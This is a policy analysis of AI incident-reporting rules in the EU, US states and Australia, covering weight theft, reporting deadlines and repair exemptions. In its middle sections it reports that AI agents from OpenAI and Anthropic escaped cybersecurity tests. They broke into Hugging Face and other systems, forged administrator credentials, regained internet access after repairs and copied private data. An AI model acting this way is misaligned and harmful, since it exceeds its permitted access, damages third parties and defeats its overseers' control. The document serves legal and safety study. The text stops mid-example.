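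The code's glossary defines exfiltration more broadly than usual, to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as well as their transfer. The definition covers models that copy themselves out as well as human thieves. A developer that knows an intruder opened the weights file therefore has an exfiltration to report, even if it has lost the logs that would show whether the intruder copied the file. An intruder's changes to the weights would probably also count as a serious cybersecurity breach, since the code mentions cyberattacks and treats its list of examples as incomplete. It is less clear whether malicious documents that an attacker only published online would count.

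The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer provides this to the best of its knowledge and notes what is missing. It can leave for later the root cause analysis and any related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. The states require much less detail. Under the code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

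One of the code's recitals warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer becomes aware of an incident, and developers who sign the code commit to keeping track of that information beforehand. They also agree to look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases, and to tell customers and other outsiders how to report one. They must keep the documentation for at least five years. That is much better than deleting logs after 90 days, but the requirement covers only information the developer has gathered for this purpose, and the code lets the developer decide which raw logs that includes.

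When the code came out, the chairs who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and recruit more technical experts. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, so the number of reports should be manageable. But few people have the expertise to judge whether a stolen model endangers others.

### How repair affects the EU reports

If a developer that has signed the code learns on 1 March that an intruder has copied its weights, its first report is due by 6 March. If the developer files it that day and the incident remains unresolved, an intermediate report is due by 3 April and another by 1 May, because the code requires an update at least every four weeks. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 April, it can skip the May update and must send its final report within 60 days, by 19 June.

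Now suppose the developer shuts out the intruder and completes its other corrective measures by 3 March. It still has to send the first report by 6 March, but that report will describe a finished response. The developer doesn't have to send four-weekly updates, and its final report is due earlier, on 2 May.

This depends on what "resolved" means. Under the glossary, the developer must have adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" let a developer resolve a theft even though it can never recover the weights. Otherwise, it would have to send updates about the theft indefinitely.

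The developer decides when it has met this standard. It might declare too early that an incident is resolved so that it can stop sending updates, but it would then have to explain the cause in full within 60 days. It might also delay the declaration to postpone that explanation, although each update must include any new information available. In either case it must still file the first report, so the AI Office would at least know enough to ask questions, unlike the Australian regulator under section 26WF.

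Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, on high-risk AI systems, goes further and restricts some repairs. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that found a backdoor in a medical AI system would therefore have to be careful about experimenting with fine-tuning on its only copy of the model. The rule suits AI models because an attempted repair can leave a backdoor in place while destroying the evidence of how it worked.

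### Whether a theft by an outsider is a serious incident

The code lists the exfiltration of weights among the events to report, but it isn't clear that a theft by an outsider meets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail in any conflict. A developer could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to thefts that meet that definition.

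An ordinary theft is hard to fit within the definition for two reasons. First, the definition refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system, whereas a thief takes the weights of a model, and the weights of an unreleased model in storage may not yet be part of any system. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) avoids this problem by reading the definition as an incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model. That reading makes sense because Article 55 is about models, but it departs from the definition's wording.

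The other obstacle is the harm requirement, since a theft doesn't by itself kill anyone or shut down a power station. The best argument is probably that it causes serious harm to property, because weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and are valuable trade secrets. But the Act, unlike the state laws, doesn't specify whether property includes intangible assets, and the developer still has its own copy. If the stolen weights contain memorised personal data, the theft might also involve a breach of the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right.

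The European Commission's *Recital 115* points towards the narrower reading. In its wording, the duty arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Stealing a model is neither developing nor using it. If a thief later used the stolen model to cause a death, that would fit the recital much better, but the EU duty would then start as late as the American ones.

However, the code sets a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches, although Article 3(49) has no such category. The other three deadlines correspond closely to the harms listed in the Act. It is hard to see why the code would include this one if the Act's list already settled which incidents count. The code is also meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and a stolen frontier model is an obvious example of such a risk.

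The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the question, because it is expressly limited to high-risk systems under Article 73 and leaves out the incidents that Article 55 covers (European Commission, 2025). *AI Act Incident Notification* questions whether the definition can be interpreted uniformly across the member states. That is less of a concern for general-purpose models, which the Commission alone supervises, so one clear statement from the AI Office could resolve most of the doubt.

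Until then, a developer that has signed the code should report a theft within five days. A developer that hasn't signed can reasonably argue that the Act doesn't require it to report a theft that causes no further harm.

### What counts as a model's involvement

The code's deadlines cover cases where "the involvement of their model" led to one of the listed outcomes. This wording is easy to apply when the model itself acts, as when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. It is harder to apply to the theft of a model, because the stolen model did not lead to the breach in the ordinary sense. But the glossary's definition of exfiltration includes theft by an "unauthorised actor", so the drafters must have meant "involvement" to cover a model that is only the target.

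The same phrase determines when the five days begin. Suppose a developer finds an intruder in its network on 1 March, suspects on 10 March that the intruder reached the server holding the weights, and confirms it on 20 March. Under the code, a reasonable suspicion is enough about what the model's involvement led to, but the five days begin when the developer becomes "aware" of that involvement. A cautious developer would count from 10 March and report by 15 March. Another might wait for confirmation and report by 25 March, ten days later, which the code's wording doesn't clearly rule out.

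It is also unclear how much a stolen model can change before it stops counting as the developer's. The code treats fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model, which suggests that a developer would have to report a death caused by a copy that a thief had modified. It would probably not have to report one caused by a separate model that a competitor had trained on the original's answers. In either case, the developer may have no way to recognise that the model was derived from its own.

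### What a voluntary code binds

The code's chairs describe it as a voluntary tool, so a provider doesn't break the law merely by missing the five-day deadline. The binding duty, in Article 55, is to report without undue delay. Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

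The deadlines therefore have an indirect effect. A signatory that reports a theft on day four has good evidence that it acted in time, while one that reports on day twelve lacks that evidence and has to explain why the delay was not undue. A company that never signed must also avoid undue delay, but it has not promised to meet any particular deadline. The Commission could still reasonably use the code to judge what other developers consider feasible.

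Signing can also create a duty that the Act may not contain. If a court decided that an ordinary theft was not a serious incident, a signatory that had not reported one would have broken its commitment but not infringed Article 55(1)(c). The Commission would then have no obvious basis for fining the signatory under that provision and would have to rely on something else, such as the duty to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

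### High-risk systems and Article 73

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. The provider may submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

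Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* leaves the date of Article 73 unchanged. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and most of the duties on their providers, now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU postponed these rules partly because the technical standards were late.

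The regulation also changed who receives some of these reports. They normally go to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. If a company has built a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office instead, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products. The company could then report an incident under both Articles 55 and 73 to the same office.

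### The five sets of rules compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and the code | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026; main high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Clock starts | Discovery | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement | Awareness of the incident |
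| First report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 2, 10 or 15 days at the latest |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | A complete report if the first was incomplete |
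| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authority or AI Office |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Generally not reportable | Generally not reportable | Generally not reportable | 5 days under the code; unclear under the Act | Only if another listed harm follows |
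| Remedial-action exemption | None | None | None | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Depends on the supervising authority |

Suppose a large developer covered by the state laws and Article 55 learns at noon on 1 February 2027 that someone has stolen its weights and used them in an attack that killed a person. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on 4 February. Under the code, it must report the theft by 6 February and the death by 11 February, though one report could cover both. Its report to California is due by 16 February. If the attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused other serious harm, the developer would have to file only the report due on 6 February, and only if it had signed the code.

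## How the rules applied to actual incidents

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives had told the staff and the board in April 2023, but had not told the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

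No law specifically required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Breach laws protected personal information, OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, and no AI incident law was in force. OpenAI therefore decided for itself whether to report, much as a company does under section 26WF of Australia's Privacy Act, but without a legal test to apply. Logs could support its belief about customer data. Its belief that the hacker was a private individual was closer to a guess, and a private individual can still sell what they have taken.

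The newer AI laws might not have changed the outcome. The hacker copied conversations, not model weights, so the incident would have fallen outside the definitions in the state laws. The EU's code of practice covers any serious cybersecurity breach, but the developer would still have been the first to decide whether this one was serious.

### The Hugging Face timeline

In the 2026 incidents that tested the new rules, developers' own models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. No models were stolen, but developers covered by AI reporting rules had to decide whether an event was reportable, when the reporting period had begun and whom to tell.

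In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity; they decide that the test can continue |
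| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
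| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23 July | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has notified it |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection of the intrusion to "earlier this week". The disclosure came out on a Thursday, so the company probably took three days or less to go public. By then it had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. If the company had detected the intrusion on Monday 13 July and immediately been certain that personal data were involved, the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on the day of publication. But it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data, so the 72 hours may not have started.

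Hugging Face's early notice was incomplete but useful. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, but users could replace their tokens without waiting for that reconstruction.

OpenAI took longer to discover its own part. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later was about agent activity inside OpenAI's own network that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records. If the companies had not been in contact, they might have kept investigating the same attack separately.

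Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them about the incident before making it public, according to The Indian Express. That dates the notice to 21 July at the latest. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* quotes a Commission spokesman confirming on 23 July that the Commission had received it. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach was 25 July, and OpenAI met it at least four days early.

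### The warnings before the intrusion

The deadline would have been sooner if the clock started with the earlier warnings. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service without permission. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a compromised internal tool had not yet seriously harmed anyone. A report filed on the deadline probably would not have prevented the intrusion, since the Commission would have had one day to react and did not gain its enforcement powers until August.

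In late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders responsible for responding to the July alert did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Under a rule like HIPAA's, which counts what any employee knows, the reporting clock could have started in May, if what the team saw was reportable at all. It would probably have started later under a rule like Australia's, which looks to what more senior staff know.

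The repairs made after the alert of 5 July show the risk of remedial-action exemptions. OpenAI took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents regained access to the internet by another route. If an exemption for timely repair had applied, OpenAI could have claimed it in good faith on 7 July, a day before the repair proved inadequate. Without a report, a regulator would have had no reason to ask whether the repair had worked.

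OpenAI also published its account in stages, although no law set the timetable. OpenAI (2026) released a preliminary account on 21 July. A week later it added that the models had used four accounts on four other services in the incident, and that it was still notifying the owners of affected services. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure from security researchers and executives for the remaining details. OpenAI published the full report, which included the warnings from May, June and early July, on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. Hugging Face would have gained little from waiting for the full report, but a regulator that saw only the July account would have missed the evidence most relevant to judging whether OpenAI had responded properly.

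### Anthropic's review of its tests

In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity evaluations, apparently prompted by the Hugging Face incident. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the company checked more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic disclosed the three cases on 30 July, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), and had disclosed a fourth by 9 September.

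In the earliest case, at least 90 days passed between the intrusion and the public disclosure. Very little of that time would count against Anthropic under a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an intrusion. The same Commission officials said that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had informed them before going public. Its notice therefore met the code's five-day deadline if it recognised the first intrusion on 25 July or later. If it recognised one earlier in July, whether it met the deadline depends on when it told the Commission.

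A rule based on what a diligent company would have discovered might have started the reporting period in April. Anthropic had the records of its own tests, and a review of them was enough to find the intrusions. But there were only three cases in 140,000 runs, and before July few people would have expected a developer to search every run for a break-in at another company. A developer that fails to check after these disclosures would have a much weaker excuse.

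The EU code's commitment to search outside sources for incidents would have been little help here, because the evidence was in Anthropic's own files.

### Whether the state laws required a report

Only California's reporting duty was in force in July 2026. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the Hugging Face intrusion may not meet the definition of a critical safety incident that the three state laws share. Three of the definition's four parts require harm that did not occur in this case, so the intrusion could qualify only under the fourth, which covers a model's use of deception against its developer.

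The rule applies only if the model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have done so, because the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the facts public in July did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's August report somewhat strengthens the case for deception, because it describes agents forging administrator credentials that an OpenAI service accepted as genuine. This is arguably a deceptive technique, even though it fooled a machine and not a person.

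The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement was arguably met. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment, and did not plan for an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that it had asked the models to find and exploit weaknesses, and had removed safeguards so that they would try.

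Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest element to satisfy, because most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and this incident caused limited financial harm. The harm fell far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar damage in the statute. Their argument is weaker after August, when OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. After saying so publicly, OpenAI would struggle to tell California that the incident revealed no material increase in risk. Still, the state would have to establish all the elements, and the deception element remains doubtful.

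Arnold and Llerena's most persuasive objection is that the test is circular. A developer or regulator may need a detailed investigation to decide whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous, but an incident report is meant to start that investigation. If the incident was reportable, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's 15-day reporting period ended on 4 August. The required form covers so little that OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained most of the information.

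The case that Anthropic had to file a state report is weaker still. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that its models had acted recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. It had told the models they were in a simulation. If Anthropic is right, a developer could discover that its model had broken into several companies and not have to report it in California, provided the model had been open about it and nobody was injured.

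### The EU duty and the research exemption

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) write that the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but they warn that the Act may not cover future incidents.

The Act's wording partly supports them. Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by a model's development or use, which fits an intrusion during a developer's own tests much better than a theft by an outsider. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches also fits, because here the model itself carried out the attack.

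The incident less clearly meets the harm requirement. Hugging Face had to rebuild parts of its systems and replace credentials, and the agents copied some private data. It is debatable whether this amounts to serious harm to property or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A similar intrusion that the victim stopped sooner might cause no listed harm, and the developer could then argue that it had no statutory duty to report.

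According to Hardwareluxx, however, legal specialists doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that exception does not clearly apply here, since OpenAI and Anthropic had intended to keep their models away from real companies during the tests. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that a Commission official says the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and this affects the EU market.

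The exemption is easier to argue for an unreleased model than for one already on sale. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, played a smaller part, although its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could say it was testing a special configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards, but it could hardly describe the model as unreleased. The Commission would have had a harder case if the prototype had acted alone.

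The exemption sensibly lets developers experiment without having to comply with the full Act for every prototype. It makes much less sense once a model being tested has broken into someone else's computers, because the victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, and an unreleased model may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. The Commission's reading therefore serves the purpose of incident reporting better, but no court has yet decided whether the text allows it.

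### Two later disputes over OpenAI's reports

OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report, but did not say when it arrived or which provision OpenAI had filed it under. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the Act's definition, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and filling a dormant wiki with messages falls far short of serious harm to property. He suggests that the code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing makes it easier to report a doubtful case.

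Without the date on which OpenAI told the Commission, outsiders cannot judge whether it reported without undue delay. The agents' activity on the wiki dated from the spring, and Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before disclosing it publicly. They may have told the Commission much earlier than the public, or at about the same time.

OpenAI filed no formal report in another case, the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Informal contact may give the AI Office the facts it needs, but it leaves no formal report to check against the deadline and the required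 contents.

OpenAI thus reported one event that may have been below the threshold and did not formally report another. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. In the EU, however, a developer that decides wrongly can face a fine.

### The Commission's response

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in August, when it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies.

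*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests by mid-October, after voluntarily handing over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. The Commission's question about the number of incidents suggests that the companies' reports had not given it complete information.

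On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, but that the decision could slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it had announced no formal investigation by 6 December.

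A formal investigation might not settle whether the companies had to report. Bloomberg's sources describe the possible violation as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which the Act treats as a separate duty from reporting. The Commission would still have to deal with the research exemption, so its decision could affect reporting indirectly. But it could fine a company for poor risk assessment without deciding whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a serious incident or when the reporting period began.

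### Unauthorised access to developers' own models

These disputes concern what models did to others. In the better-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 in which outsiders gained access to a developer's own model, they used or imitated it rather than stealing its weights.

The largest incidents are the distillation campaigns against Claude that Anthropic disclosed in February and September 2026. Nobody accessed the weights, so the state laws would not require a report even if someone were later hurt, unless the harm met one of the definition's other tests. The EU code's definition of exfiltration does not cover answers collected through a public interface. A developer could still treat a very large campaign as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the code does not clearly require it to. Anthropic published its findings anyway, including the names of the companies it held responsible. A confidential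 report to a regulator would not have made this information public.

A less certain case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised users had gained access to the model through a vendor's systems. If the report was right, they could use the model but did not necessarily have a copy of it. Anthropic could end their access by closing the accounts, so this is one of the few kinds of model compromise that a developer can largely fix quickly. The developer would still need to find out what the users had done with the model.

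In the July incident, agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, they gained administrator control of a research cluster and obtained credentials for the service that stores OpenAI's secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI later shut down the family of research models involved, moved its saved copies to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. If an outside intruder with that level of control had opened a file of model weights, the EU code's five-day deadline would have applied, but California's reporting duty would have applied only if someone was injured.

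## How a rule for AI developers could set its deadlines and exemptions

To learn of stolen model weights before anyone is injured, lawmakers must decide which compromises developers have to report regardless of harm, what event starts the reporting deadline, how long developers may investigate, whether a quick repair removes the duty to report, and who receives the report. Researchers and members of the US Congress have proposed answers to most of these questions. No published proposal appears to give AI developers both an Australian-style assessment period and an exemption for timely repair, although one bill in Congress includes something close to that exemption.

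### Compromises to report before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report model theft even if no harm has followed. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so a much lower threshold for reporting would add little work for developers. Legislatures could keep high thresholds for more demanding disclosures.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give a fuller justification in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. The exfiltration of weights would trigger escalation at once, even if nobody had confirmed any harm. They modelled this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. They would justify such a trigger when there is little time to act, severe and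 irreversible harm is probable without action, and nobody can see both the risk and the resulting harm.

Stolen weights meet the conditions on time and visibility, since the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next. Whether severe harm is probable depends on what the model can do, which is a good reason to limit the duty to the most capable models. Poisoned data that a developer catches before release meets none of the conditions. The reason to report it is that the same attacker may have poisoned other developers' data.

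Two bills in the US House of Representatives would require developers to report stolen weights even if the theft caused no harm. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's four-part definition of a critical safety incident but removes the injury condition from the parts on weights and loss of control. It would require reports within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) allows seven days and also covers attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success. Neither bill's definition mentions training data. A drafter could add deliberate tampering with data that the developer has used or is about to use, without covering every suspicious document on the web.

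Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would base the definition of an incident on the developer's own safety argument. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", using test results to argue that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, such as helping a novice attack the electricity grid. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

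Ortega draws precedents from industries where the worst accidents could kill thousands of people and companies must report some failures that hurt nobody. US nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 1 to 24 hours, depending on the severity of the event. In 2024 the operator of a Connecticut plant reported that a secondary containment, a barrier that helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had been inoperable for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Genetic engineering laboratories have 24 hours to report an organism that escapes containment. Airlines must immediately report accidents and some malfunctions, even if the malfunctions cause no harm.

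The comparison supports early reporting more strongly than it supports Ortega's definition. The nuclear regulator can specify exactly which safety systems a plant must report activating, but each AI developer would in effect write its own list. Ortega concedes that this rewards developers for making few claims, and suggests that the agency could review each case before release.

The definition would also treat thefts differently depending on the developer's case for the model's safety. A theft weakens a case that relies on the model refusing dangerous requests, because the thief can fine-tune the refusals away, but not one that relies on the model being incapable of serious harm. That distinction is sensible. However, the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would not apply to the theft of an unreleased one.

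A single urgent report doesn't suit copying through the public interface, because a campaign can run for months. Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents together if they share a root cause, as EU financial rules already require. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for events that don't need an urgent response. A quarterly report of suspected campaigns, with the number of accounts and exchanges involved, would probably be enough.

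### Near misses

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compare nine safety-critical industries and cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A rule that required reports only after harm occurred would therefore miss most incidents. Yet Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

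Moran's bill would make developers report a near miss if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or somebody else's conduct prevented it. The clause does not apply if the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. This exemption is the closest existing proposal to section 26WF for AI models, and it has a similar weakness, because the developer judges whether its safeguards or luck prevented the harm. It also leaves out cases where a defence worked, which other developers could learn from. A developer that stopped a credible attempt to steal its weights would still have to report it, because the bill lists such attempts separately.

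American aviation learns of many near misses through voluntary reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system because it does not regulate airlines. It removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied this system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. A rule that requires reports of near misses involving model weights, and leaves other near misses to voluntary reporting, would be safer.

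### The clock and the assessment period

Ortega would start the reporting clock at discovery, and Moran's bill would start it when the developer knows or reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred. Both starting points work for a theft that shows up in traffic logs but work badly for a backdoor, because scans may leave the developer suspicious indefinitely without ever giving it grounds for belief. Starting the clock when the developer has reasonable grounds for suspicion avoids this problem, provided that the first notice is short and the developer can withdraw it.

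The assessment period can then come after the first notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar when rapid reporting would interfere with the response. The developer would send a simple notice, then a thorough report once the event is over or when officials ask for it. It is hard to tell when a theft of weights is over, so the fuller report needs a fixed deadline. Thirty days would be reasonable, since a developer that has run every available scan by then will learn little by waiting longer.

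The first notice should also leave out questions that nobody can answer yet. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the number of users harmed, and whether the harm can be remedied, may be better left to a later report. After a suspected poisoning, it could take months of testing to find out whether the harm can be remedied.

A draft Australian bill would keep the 30-day assessment and add a 72-hour limit for notification afterwards, according to All IT Services, an Australian technology company. An organization could still take about 33 days from the first suspicion to notify the regulator. For AI models, requiring a notice at the start of the assessment would be a more important change.

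### Whether repair should lift the duty

OAIC's *Part 12* says the key objective of the Australian scheme is to let people protect themselves, and the exemption suits that objective. But an authority may want a report for other reasons, such as to warn other developers or check the repair. A successful repair is therefore a good reason to exempt a developer from notifying the public, but not from reporting to the authority. New South Wales makes roughly this distinction for data breaches at its public agencies.

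Experience with breach laws suggests that companies use any loophole an exemption leaves them. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that exempted encrypted data. Under these laws, companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. It is easier to establish whether a thief has the key than whether a developer has removed a backdoor, so an exemption for repaired models would leave much more room for argument.

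### Who should receive the report

Ortega would give one agency the reports, the job of coordinating an emergency response, and the power to make developers improve their security. In aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't regulate airlines, and the FAA makes the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that, without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, similarly sees a role for a board that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents.

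Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are less candid. But after a theft of model weights, a fast report matters more than a candid account of what went wrong. The first notice should go to a security agency that can contact other developers and the intelligence services the same day. An independent investigator could study the causes later, with its own access to the developer's records.

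### Three designs

These choices can produce very different rules. Suppose each of the following designs covers theft of a frontier model's weights and tampering with its training data.

| | Australian scheme carried over | Staged reports, no exemption | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice to the authority | As soon as practicable after the developer believes serious harm is likely | 72 hours after reasonable grounds for suspicion | 72 hours after reasonable grounds for suspicion |
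| Time to investigate | 30 days, before the first notice | 30 days from suspicion, ending with a fuller report | 30 days from suspicion, ending with a fuller report |
| Notice to customers and the public | As soon as practicable after the notice to the authority | Within 30 days of suspicion, if the developer has confirmed the compromise | The same, unless repair has made serious harm unlikely |
| Effect of a successful repair | Nobody outside has to hear | None | Only the authority hears, in confidence |

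In the cases that follow, "as soon as practicable" means three days.

### Weights copied on day 0

An intruder copies the weights of a developer's best model on day 0. On day 12, an analyst notices that an unusual amount of data has left the server that stores the weights. The developer locks the intruder out the next day, and on day 25 it confirms from its logs that all of the weights left the network.

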